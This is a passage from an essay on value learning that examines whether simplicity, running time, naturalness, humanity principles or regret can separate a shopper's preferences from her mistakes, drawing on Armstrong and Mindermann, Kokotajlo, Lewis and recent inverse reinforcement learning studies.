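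A bad choice of language also does more harm when inferring values than when making predictions, because no amount of data can correct it. Every decomposition of Ann's policy predicts the same purchases, so whichever account starts out ahead stays ahead. Armstrong compares this with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could count against the angels, but an engineer could use either theory to build the same satellite.

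Accounts of someone's values can make the same predictions but lead to very different actions. A commenter on the essay gives the example of someone who has never tried heroin. One account is that they don't want it. Another is that they do, since they would enjoy it and keep taking it if they started, and that not having tried it is one of their mistakes. A machine that accepted the second account would predict their behaviour perfectly, and might try to help by getting them heroin.

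## Repairing the length test

The degenerate accounts of Ann, the shopper, are short because they copy her policy π and add almost nothing. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to change the test so that copying her policy no longer gives an account an advantage, and they argue that none of them works.

### Counting running time

A short program can take an extremely long time to run, whereas people have to decide quickly, so it seems sensible to count running time as well as length. This would exclude some absurd accounts that a test of length alone would allow. For example, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a short program that simulates a whole universe until its inhabitants happen to write out someone's policy in flaming letters, and then reads the letters.

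Let l(p) and l(R) be the lengths of programs for the planner and the reward function, and let t be the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's two measures are

Kt(p, R) = the minimum of l(p) + l(R) + log t

KT(p, R) = the minimum of l(p) + l(R) + t

where the minimum is over all programs that compute p and R.

Neither measure penalizes the indifferent account, on which Ann wants nothing and just follows π. Any other account that fits her also provides a way to compute π, and the indifferent planner can use the same method with almost no added length or time.

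The greedy account, on which Ann wants to do exactly what she does, looks more vulnerable. The greedy planner scores every available action, and the reward function R_π runs π each time it scores one. If π takes a million steps and there are 1,000 actions, scoring them all takes a billion steps. The extra steps add 999 million to KT but only about 10 bits to Kt, which takes the logarithm of the time.

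A trick removes even this extra running time. For any π, we can write the program for R_π in a recognisable form that runs π, then gives 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't. We alter the greedy planner to read the reward function's program before scoring any actions. If the program has that form, the planner runs π once and takes the action π outputs. Otherwise it scores the actions as usual. The altered planner makes the same choice as the original for every reward function, so it is still the greedy planner, but with R_π it takes barely longer than π.

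The trick requires a planner that can read the reward function's program, and we could reasonably insist that planners use only the reward function's scores. KT would then heavily penalise the greedy and anti-greedy accounts, but not the indifferent account or the reversed account, on which Ann hates bargains. The reversed account takes no longer to run than the intended one, apart from a few minus signs.

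### Restricting the planner, the reward or the balance between them

In the toy code for Ann, limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function favours an unintended account. The intended planner takes three symbols and the greedy planner takes one, so a limit on planners favours the greedy account. The intended reward function takes five symbols and the indifferent account's takes one, so a limit on reward functions favours the indifferent account.

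Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths looks more promising. If neither part may be more than twice as long as the other, the intended account, whose parts have three and five symbols, passes, and all three degenerate accounts fail. Armstrong and Mindermann complain that most proposals like this come from a wish to escape their result rather than from any understanding of planners and rewards. They also describe a way around the requirement. We divide the situations Ann might face into two sets by some simple rule, and use the indifferent account in one set and the greedy account in the other. By choosing the rule, we can divide the length between planner and reward in any proportion we like.

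For example, we can divide Ann's situations by whether the item is on sale. When it is, the planner makes her buy it regardless of what she wants. At full price, she buys exactly when she is tired, so we give her a reward for buying exactly then. In the toy code, the planner is "sale or best" and the reward function is "buy = tired". Each takes three symbols, so the account is balanced, and its total of 6 is less than the 8 symbols we first needed for the intended account. On this account, Ann enjoys shopping when she is tired, and when she is rested, sale signs make her buy things she doesn't want.

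If we divide the situations by tiredness instead, the shorter version of the intended account is "tired or best" and "buy = sale", which also takes six symbols. Ann's policy, "sale or tired", treats the two conditions alike, so we can't use length or balance to decide which condition shows what she wants and which one interferes. We prefer the account on which she likes bargains because we already know that people like to save money and that tiredness impairs judgement.

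Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their split account may not be the shortest balanced one for a real person, but they see no reason to expect the intended account to be shorter. Although this argument is weaker than their proof about the original test, anyone who proposes a balance requirement needs such a reason.

### Whether the same argument would rule out physics

Kokotajlo replied to the paper in 2019 that its argument proves too much. Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the initial conditions of the universe and the laws that produce everything else from them. If C stands for the initial conditions, L for the laws and E for the complete history of the universe, then L(C) = E. This equation has degenerate solutions too. The universe could have started as an empty void, with a law that E then happens. Or the initial conditions could already contain all of E, with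 laws that do nothing. Both pairs are about as short as any pair can be, because each needs little more than the shortest program for E. Yet most philosophers of science wouldn't conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

He also pointed out a gap in the argument. The degenerate accounts of Ann all contain π, and the shortest way to write π might be as p(R), with the intended planner and the intended reward function. The intended account would then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they would contain it. Kokotajlo doubts this, but nothing in the paper rules it out. Its reasons for thinking the intended account is complicated don't show that the account is more complicated than the shortest program for π.

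Kokotajlo is right about the gap. If the hypothesis were true, we could find Ann's mistakes by compressing a full record of her behaviour as far as possible and then looking at the parts of the resulting program.

Armstrong answered by comparing the accounts to compressed files. The file for a degenerate account unpacks into a picture of Ann's policy, while the file for the intended account unpacks into that picture plus a very intricate one of her mistakes. The second file has to be larger unless the picture of her mistakes follows from the picture of her policy. Kokotajlo objected that whether it follows is exactly what they disagree about. Armstrong accepted that it might, but took the failure to find a simple derivation as evidence that there isn't one. This is weak evidence, and neither settled the point.

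Armstrong was not very worried about the particular degenerate accounts in the paper, because a couple of bits of extra information would exclude them. But close relatives would remain, and excluding those would take more and more information, until we had specified the intended account by hand. The account on which sale signs override Ann's wishes is one such relative. However, Armstrong assumes that we would have to exclude the relatives more or less one at a time. A general assumption, such as that people are nearly rational, might exclude many at once.

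Armstrong's strongest answer is that even if the intended account is the shortest, the reversed one is only a few bits longer, so a small change of language could make it the shorter of the two. Kokotajlo thought that if this were a good objection, simplicity would be useless everywhere, because any theory has a bizarre counterpart in which two changes cancel out. Armstrong replied that simplicity does work elsewhere, so values must be different.

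The difference is practical, as it was with the invisible angels. Engineers can build the same satellite using either of two equivalent theories, but an assistant who relies on the reversed account of Ann will fill her basket with the things she least wants.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply argued that we can predict behaviour without dividing it into a planner and a reward function, just as we can predict events without separating laws from initial conditions. We need the division to answer some counterfactual questions. The policy π already covers what Ann would do in situations that never arise, but it doesn't tell us what she would do if she wanted something else or stopped making mistakes. Similarly, in physics, the law "E happens" implies that history would have been the same however the universe had begun. The commenter thought that if the simplest laws answer such questions correctly,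 that would be because the world really runs on simple laws that stay the same when the initial conditions change. They would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

In practice an observer sees only some of what an agent does, so even ordinary predictions can fail when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for an agent's model of the world. Behaviour only partly determines that model, so there is a range of things the agent might do after its environment changes.

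The commenter also argued that many accounts are about as short as the intended one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the intended one were the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that most of these accounts are a simpler account with a pointless twist added, and a search for the shortest would never pick them. This is a good answer for twisted accounts, but it doesn't help with the two balanced accounts of Ann, since neither is a twisted version of the other.

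People do sometimes seem to use simplicity to judge motives. Kokotajlo describes someone who apparently wants to help the poor, but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. We could explain each of these facts separately, or explain them all by saying that the person wants others to think they care. Many of us would accept the shorter explanation. But both explanations assume a fairly sensible person with familiar motives, so we are only using simplicity to choose from a short list that we drew up on other grounds.

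Physicists have one more advantage over someone interpreting Ann. They can test a proposed law under new initial conditions, for instance by dropping a second stone from a different height. To test a proposed planner in the same way, we would have to give Ann a new goal and know what it was. We can sometimes do this, for example by paying her to find the cheapest basket of groceries.

### Looking at the program behind the behaviour

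So far the test has looked only at what Ann does. If we could read the program in her head, we might not need to guess how it divides into wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this idea with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can call or fold, and then the hand ends. If she wants money, she should call when she expects to win. If she wants Bob instead, and would like to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, she should call when she expects to lose, so the two reward functions are exact opposites for this one decision.

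Alice calls. Here are two programs that could have produced her decision:

- **Money:** estimate the chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above 0.5.
- **Love:** estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and call if it is below 0.5.

Under the first program she ignores Bob's confidence and expects to win, while under the second she takes it seriously and expects to lose. Her behaviour is the same under both, but her motive seems obvious once we see the program.

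It seems obvious because we have read the labels. The second program contains a number that depends on Bob's behaviour, and Alice calls when the number is low. If the number stands for Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. But if it stands for Bob's chance of winning, and is low because Alice thinks confident players are usually bluffing, she calls because she expects to win his money. The program is the same in both cases, and a brain has no labels to show which chance the number stands for.

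We could watch more hands and see whether the number tends to be high when Alice goes on to win or when Bob does. That would be good evidence, and it is close to Lewis's idea that a state's content depends on its typical causes. But it relies on the normative assumption that Alice is usually right about who will win. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that we could tell whether Alice wants love or money by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

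Knowing the mechanism is still useful. For example, if Alice's brain never processes the cards, we can reject the account in which she calculates the odds from them. But the parts we find may not correspond to a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo expects a mature science of the mind to describe many components, and thinks people would then disagree about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. More neuroscience might not resolve that disagreement.

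### Learning biases and rewards together

If simplicity isn't enough, we can add an assumption and test how much it helps. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of the agents also acted somewhat randomly. A neural network had to learn what each type of agent wanted and how it planned.

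The researchers assumed an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. That assumption doesn't rule out the reversed account, so they tried two further ones. In one method, they assumed the agents were nearly rational and started the network off as an imitation of a perfect planner. In the other, they assumed the observer knew the rewards on 7,000 grids and had to infer them on another 1,000. They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

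| Method | Reward, average over all agents | Reward, perfect planner | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume planning with random noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn from a near-rational start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

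The last row shows that without either assumption, the network predicted the agent's moves on new grids better than any other method, but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. We would expect this if prediction doesn't require the right division into planner and reward.

Shah and colleagues were fairly cautious about their results. Neural networks were poor planners, and the loss from using one outweighed the gain from learning the biases. When they replaced the network with an exact planning method, they recovered 98.1% of the reward if the agent was a perfect planner. The same method recovered only 8.7% when the agent's choices were noisy, so exact planning didn't help when the assumption about the agent was wrong.

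In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling the planner. They collect examples of behaviour along with the rewards behind it, and train a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum score for every type of agent.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, where 0 means that the object got no closer to its goal and 1 means that it was there the whole time. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.903, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. In another experiment, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The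 method still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards, because it had learned from the known examples that this demonstrator's movements point the wrong way.

So examples with known rewards can solve even the problem of the reversed account, which no measure of length can do. But somebody has to supply the rewards, and the behaviour has to be the same kind in training and in use. In a simulation, the programmer can read off the rewards. We can also pay people to pursue a goal in a laboratory, but Ann may not make the same mistakes with her friends as she does in a paid shopping task. Schwarzer and colleagues say that estimating rewards from other signals, such as stated preferences or facial expressions, is an important open problem.

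### What remains open once we assume a planner

Most practical methods assume a rough model of how people choose, and this can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%.

Even a correct assumption about the planner doesn't determine the reward function completely. Suppose people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that their behaviour is then compatible with every reward function of the form

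R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

Here Φ assigns any number we like to each situation, and the discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. In effect, the person gets a bonus for being in a situation and has it deducted on moving to the next one. Over time the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for the bonus at the start, which no choice can affect.

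This is much milder than not knowing whether Ann likes bargains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the usual assumptions about planners, the leftover ambiguity does no harm if we use the inferred rewards in the environment where we learned them. But we can't count on them in a new environment, where actions may lead to different situations and the repayments may no longer cancel. The paper also shows that even a slight mistake about the discount factor, or about what actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards, so an assumption that is nearly true of people may not be good enough.

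If we also have to infer beliefs, we have even more to work out from the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together contain more unknown numbers than the policy can determine. With ten situations and three actions, for example, a policy gives us 20 independent probabilities, but the reward function alone has 30 numbers, and beliefs about what each action leads to add another 270. We therefore have to make some assumption, such as that we know the rewards or that people's beliefs are correct.

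A more detailed theory of choice can reduce what we have to assume. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who decide how much effort to put into learning about their options. If the theory is right, an economist can recover the cost of attention and one part of what people value without knowing what they believed beforehand. Choices reveal only some features of the other part unless the economist knows something about those beliefs.

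*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that more data of the same kind won't always help. Suppose a person's records would look the same under two hypotheses, but the best action differs between them. A program that sees only the records must give each answer with the same probability under both. Its chances of being right under each hypothesis therefore add up to at most 1, so under at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more.

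*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden difference is a bias. Suppose Ann chooses between two restaurants, which serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, but she remembers half of her bad meals as good. She will remember good meals 90% and 70% of the time. Someone with a perfect memory, choosing between restaurants that really were that good, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. In simulations of this kind, programs given up to 800 choices correctly classified users as biased or unbiased only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

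The researchers then let the observer interfere. They simulated unbiased users and users with confirmation bias, who tend to overlook bad results from an option they already think is good. When the observer made a favourite option fail repeatedly, unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it. The observer needed 16 rounds to tell them apart fairly reliably if it could force them to keep choosing that option, and 27 if it couldn't. The same test reveals nothing about some fixed biases, such as remembering half of one's good meals as bad, and the researchers leave open which interventions would expose a bias like Ann's. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would be intolerable for a real user and that nobody should use fabricated results outside a simulation.

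This success is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. Their observer already knows what Ann would do after any number of failures, and still can't tell whether she is stubborn or just likes the restaurant. Biechy and colleagues' observer can tell because it assumes that every user wants good meals and that the only question is whether they have one particular bias.

Some engineers build such an assumption into the robot's interaction with its user. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot works out which features of a task its teacher's demonstrations have neglected, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. It treats the new demonstrations as good evidence of how much the teacher cares about those features, and as poor evidence of anything else. This is sensible with a cooperative teacher, but it assumes that what people do when they are paying attention shows what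 they value, and that what they do when distracted may be a mistake.

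## Checking whether naturalness removes the degenerate accounts

Description length couldn't separate what Ann wants from the mistakes she makes, even when the test also counted running time. Lewis's proposal might, because it requires an interpreter to consider the wants each account gives Ann, and some of the degenerate accounts give her very strange ones. Neither Lewis nor Armstrong and Mindermann combined the two tests, so the scoring below extends their ideas.

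### The theory with one axiom

Lewis took the laws of nature to be part of the simplest and most informative theory of the world, and saw that an invented predicate could make any theory look simple. For any theory S, let F be a predicate that applies to everything in a world where S is true, and to nothing in any other world. We can then replace S with one axiom:

∀x Fx (everything is F)

This axiom is true in exactly the same worlds as S, so it contains the same information. It is just as short even if S lists every truth. We would never have to give up information for simplicity, so the best theory would include every truth, and even the fact that all the coins in Karl's pocket are silver would be a law of nature.

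Lewis's solution is to require every basic predicate to stand for a perfectly natural property. This rules out F as a basic predicate, so anyone who wants to use it has to define it, and the definition will be about as long as S. Lewis admitted that it was still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but he thought the problem was no longer insoluble.

The greedy account, on which Ann wants to do exactly what she does, seems to put everything of interest into the meaning of one invented word, as with F. Suppose we call an action "annish" if Ann's policy picks it in her situation. In the toy code, the greedy account is then just "best" and "annish". We could describe anyone in two symbols this way, however complicated their behaviour.

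Lewis's restriction to natural predicates rules out "annish", so the greedy account again takes six symbols, "best" and "buy = (sale or tired)". But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't need such a word, because their reward function R_π specifies the whole policy. Their proof that the greedy account is close to the shortest possible still holds if a language with only natural predicates has short programs for their basic operations.

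The naturalness requirement even rules out some languages that would have helped, such as the one in which the program "0" outputs the intended account. Like F, that "0" is a short name for something long, so someone who bans F should ban it too.

### Six accounts of Ann

Lewis also used naturalness to limit what people can believe and want, and this counts more strongly against the greedy account. Suppose that on twelve scattered days last year, Ann left a bargain on the shelf because she overlooked the sale sign. Every account that fits her behavior has to cover those days, so they all get longer. The intended account adds lapses of attention to the planner, while the greedy account adds exceptions to the reward function. On the greedy account, Ann wanted bargains all year except on those twelve days, when she wanted to leave them behind, which is as gerrymandered as Lewis's desire about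 being born on a Monday.

Lewis's limit applies to what Ann wants, not to how her brain turns wants into actions. It therefore counts against the greedy account but not the intended one, although both contain the same irregularities. A real person's policy also includes every stumble and slip of the tongue, and the greedy account treats each as something the person wanted for its own sake.

This objection doesn't apply if the policy is regular. "Buy if it's on sale or I'm tired" is an ordinary rule, and wanting to follow it is an ordinary desire.

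The objection does not apply to the indifferent account, on which Ann wants nothing, because that account puts all the irregularities into the planner, and a reward function of 0 has no content that could be unnatural. It also does not apply to the reversed account, because −R involves the same properties as R. If liking bargains is a natural enough attitude, so is disliking them.

All these accounts satisfy p(R) = π, so they fit perfectly in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Lewis's stricter idea of fit requires people to choose something they rank at least as high as any alternative. If we treat Ann's rewards as her utilities and assume she knows what she is buying, we can count how often she does this in her four situations (on sale or full price, rested or tired). The lengths are for the shortest versions in the toy code, with "buy = sale" as the intended reward function. The last row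 adds an account on which Ann finds shopping comforting when she is tired.

| Account | Lewis's fit | Length | Naturalness of contents | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 3 of 4 | 6 | Good | Good: ordinary wants and a familiar weakness |
| Reversed | 1 of 4 | 7 | Good | Bad: she wants to miss bargains |
| Indifferent | 4 of 4 | 4 | Nothing to object to | Bad: she wants nothing |
| Greedy | 4 of 4 | 6 | Good here, bad if π is irregular | Good here, bad if π is irregular |
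| Anti-greedy | 0 of 4 | 7 | Same as greedy | Bad: she hates all she does |
| Comfort | 4 of 4 | 6 | Good | Good: ordinary wants |

The indifferent account fits Ann's choice perfectly because Lewis asks only that her choice rank "at least as high" as the alternatives. If she values everything at 0, all her options tie, so any choice meets this condition. Humanity rules this account out. Elliott quotes Lewis as saying that everyday psychology limits the basic desires people can "have or lack", and someone who doesn't care about pain, hunger or company lacks too many of them.

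An interpreter might respond by giving Ann an ordinary want, such as saving every penny, and keeping the planner that ignores it, so that the want never affects what she does. Wanting to save money is neither unnatural nor inhuman. However, Ann acts against this supposed desire in three of her four situations, and for Lewis a state counts as a desire only if it typically causes suitable behaviour.

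The same requirement rules out the reversed and anti-greedy accounts. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis leaves room for a determined deceiver, and even for a madman whose mental states have haywire causes and effects. But he thinks that if a state keeps departing from the principles of everyday psychology, it eventually no longer counts as a desire. A state that normally makes people avoid something is an aversion to it, even if an interpreter calls it a desire.

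This answers the reversed account much better than any measure of length can. But it depends on assuming that people are roughly rational, and it doesn't use naturalness.

### Comfort shopping

The comfort account is harder to dismiss. On this account, Ann likes bargains and also likes to buy herself something when she is worn out. Paying full price after a bad day is then no more of a mistake than paying for a massage. We can compare it with the intended account in the toy code:

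- **Intended:** the planner is "tired or best" and the reward function is "buy = sale".
- **Comfort:** the planner is "best" and the reward function is "buy = (sale or tired)".

The two accounts use the same six symbols. The only difference is that the second puts "tired" and "or" in the reward function instead of the planner, so a lapse is counted as a preference.

In this simple example, the comfort account is the same planner-reward pair as the greedy account. We called that pair degenerate when we got it by copying Ann's policy, but it is also a believable description of a person. The two accounts would differ for a real shopper, because the comfort account could attribute her oversights and slips to the planner and treat only the purchases she makes when tired as something she wanted. So even when naturalness rules out the greedy account, it doesn't rule out the comfort account.

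Humanity doesn't help either, since plenty of people find shopping comforting and plenty lose self-control when they are tired. If fit comes first, as on Elliott's reading of Lewis, the comfort account even wins, because it fits four situations and its rival fits three. Lewis could reply that people need only be near enough to rational, and that his principles concern what a state typically causes, so a few tired purchases shouldn't count for much. But this reply treats tiredness as an exceptional condition, and being tired in the evening is typical of human life.

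The choice matters to anyone who wants to look after Ann. On the comfort account, they might leave a catalogue by her chair on a bad evening, and on the intended account they should hide it.

A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two similar examples. If we assume people are always rational, a friend who got drunk and knocked over someone's dresser must have planned both. Someone who drinks a lot of coffee may want it, or may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it.

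This difficulty affects even the standard demonstrations of irrationality, such as the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with inconsistent preferences poorer each time round. Another commenter, on Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions*, points out that repeating the trades would be rational for someone who enjoyed making them. We don't believe that people enjoy this, but the commenter says that ruling it out requires an account of what sorts of things people care about, which a policy alone can't supply.

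### What could show that it was a lapse

If Ann says the next morning that she shouldn't have bought the thing, we would usually take this as evidence of a lapse. Armstrong examines regret in an earlier essay, also called *Normative assumptions*. In its example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone.

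Let α be how much more they value the sword than the phone, and β how much more they value saying "happy" than "unhappy" in general. Let γ be the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the sword, and δ the extra value of saying it after getting the phone. If the person is fully rational, their answers tell us that

β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

If they are fully anti-rational, and always choose what they want least, both signs are reversed. We learn nothing about α in either case, because the person didn't choose the gift. To conclude that they wanted the sword (α ≥ 0), we have to assume that expressions of regret are sincere.

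That assumption still doesn't rule out an anti-rational person. Perhaps they wanted the sword, also wanted to lie about it, and failed at lying. So Armstrong lets them influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they seem rational. An interpreter could insist that they are rational about gifts and anti-rational about speaking, but a planner with two settings is more complicated than one with a single setting. Simplicity helps here only because we have already assumed that the regret is sincere.

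Armstrong is cautious about relying on regret, because what people say about a present depends on who gave it to them. Once we add a complicated description of when to trust regret, simplicity helps us much less. A commenter also imagines someone who regrets every choice they make, and we could learn nothing from that person's regret. Ann's case has a further problem, because by morning the comfort has worn off and only the bill is left. To use her regret against the comfort account, we have to assume that she regrets the decision and not just the bill.

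We could ask Ann directly whether she buys things for comfort or because her guard is down, but this assumes that she is honest and knows the answer. Armstrong points out that training a program to recognise lies and self-deception would still rely on people's word, because someone has to label the examples. People's answers also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions affected what people said about their values. In another study, Slovic and Tversky (1974) argued with people about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some participants changed their minds.

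Ann's behavior after a night's sleep may be better evidence. She might return her purchase, but the comfort account can explain that, because she has already had the comfort and would now like the money. It is harder to explain why she would give her bank card to a friend before a long shift. An interpreter who keeps the comfort account might say that her values change with how tired she is. We can call the purchase a lapse only if we assume that Ann judges her interests better when she is rested.

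This assumption is reasonable but not obviously right. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational, because time of day and appetite are relevant to what one wants to eat. People do think it irrational to offer more for something after hearing a random high number. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mostly a theory of what shouldn't matter. For Ann, we have to decide whether tiredness is more like appetite, which is relevant to a choice, or the random number, which isn't.

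Armstrong makes the same point by varying what changes a buyer's offer. If a random number changes it, that is a bias. If the seller has complimented or insulted the buyer, the change seems partly reasonable, and if the exchange will be broadcast to the world, it seems entirely reasonable. On this view, we tend to explain people by a few broad concerns, such as honour or shame, and to treat small, isolated preferences as quirks. So if Ann also runs a bath and phones her sister when she is tired, comfort looks like something she values. If she only buys kitchen gadgets, the buying looks more like a weakness. This also uses simplicity, but it depends on the stories people tell about themselves, not on the length of a program.

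Long experience doesn't settle the matter either, even though people often give up habits that do nothing for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what we can infer about someone who is still learning to get what they want. A "no-regret" learner is, roughly, someone whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. If we assume only that a person learns this way, we can work out which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. If Ann has bought things when tired for twenty years, the assumption implies that she prefers to, so we would choose the comfort account. But someone with a lifelong weakness isn't a no-regret learner, so by making the assumption we would have ruled out a lapse before we looked.

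The paper infers more by assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses an option more often the better that option is. We can then also estimate how strong the learner's preferences are, with an error that depends on how often the learner has been in each situation. However, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate every reward exactly, and the paper acknowledges that people's rationality is more limited than that.

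In some activities, we can take the reward for granted. Rawat and Rust give the example of players who are serving. We can set their reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes it easier to work out what they believe. Shopping has no score, so we can't start from an agreed goal to work out what Ann believes or where she goes wrong.

### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong doesn't think any fact about Ann, independent of our assumptions, settles whether her tired purchases are lapses. For Armstrong, saying that someone has certain preferences is taking a stance towards them, which means choosing to interpret them in a certain way for some purpose. This develops an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it, that we project beliefs and desires onto what is fundamentally a physical system. While Dennett's stance is useful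 for prediction, Armstrong's is for working out what would satisfy someone, and stances that make the same predictions can disagree about what would satisfy them.

Other people's preferences don't feel like something we project onto them. Armstrong explains this by saying that evolution has given people similar ways of understanding one another, so they tend to make the same assumptions without noticing. These assumptions also make prediction easier for us, because we model other people using our own minds, but they wouldn't necessarily help a machine without a humanlike mind. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that humans are always fully rational, without being wrong. It would in effect have accepted the comfort account for every human mistake.

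Lewis would disagree. He called himself a realist about beliefs and desires, and took them to be inner states that cause behaviour. In his view, everyday psychology partly defines the words "belief" and "desire", and the facts about people determine which of their states deserve those names. Elliott compares our grasp of everyday psychology to our grasp of grammar. We follow the principles without being able to state them, but can recognise them when someone else does.

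On this view, Armstrong's AI would have made a mistake. Elliott quotes Lewis as saying that ordinary people know "our rationality is very imperfect". If everyday psychology holds that people often act against their own interests, a theory on which nobody ever does so isn't a theory of desires in the ordinary sense. This seems a good reason to reject the comfort account as a description of all human error, but it doesn't tell us whether Ann's purchase last Tuesday was an error.

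Elliott stresses that everyday psychology is imprecise and may not settle how to describe rare or unusual cases. Lewis thought it wasn't worth deciding in advance how to describe situations that will probably never come up. That is a good reason to leave philosophers' puzzles unsettled, but it is common for tired people to buy things they don't need. If everyday psychology doesn't determine when such a purchase is a lapse, then much of what ordinary people want is indeterminate.

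### Humanity and normative assumptions

Armstrong uses normative assumptions to choose between planner-reward pairs with the same policy, and Lewis uses principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit a person equally well. The principles of humanity are therefore normative assumptions by Armstrong's definition. We can express both as a starting probability that favours some accounts over others. Armstrong says that normative assumptions are "part of the definition of the human reward function", which is very close to Lewis's view that his principles are part of what it is to have a desire.

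However, "normative assumption" covers more than humanity does. The requirement that people be roughly rational is also a normative assumption, but Lewis counts most of it as fit. He could probably count the assumption about regret as fit too. If everyday psychology includes the claim that people don't usually regret getting what they wanted, then a tendency to prevent regret is part of a desire's typical role, and Ann's regret is evidence about which of her states are desires.

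The two views differ more about where the principles get their authority. Armstrong thinks we should judge a normative assumption by whether we would be comfortable with the definition of human values it gives, not as correct or incorrect in itself. People and cultures would differ in their answers. For Lewis, the principles come from a theory that people already share, and one of these principles refers to naturalness, which is supposed to be the same for everyone. An interpreter can't adopt new principles just because they give more agreeable results.

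People may not all share one theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that charity, as people ordinarily understand it, is "in the eye of the beholder". Three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would charitably describe the same person in three different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller (1984) in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A defender of Lewis can answer that people may share a theory and still apply it differently, as two doctors can share a textbook and disagree about a patient. But if the theories differ, people may mean slightly different things by "desire", and Ann's purchase could be a lapse under one meaning but not another.

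In practice, it often won't matter which view we take. Someone who trusts Ann's regret will keep the catalogue away from her whether they think the meaning of "desire" requires that trust or see it as an assumption they have chosen. The view they take does affect how they can argue with someone who ignores her regret. If Lewis is right, they can say that this person has misunderstood what it is to want something. If Armstrong is right, they can say only that the person's assumptions lead to treating Ann in ways that most people, probably including Ann, wouldn't accept.
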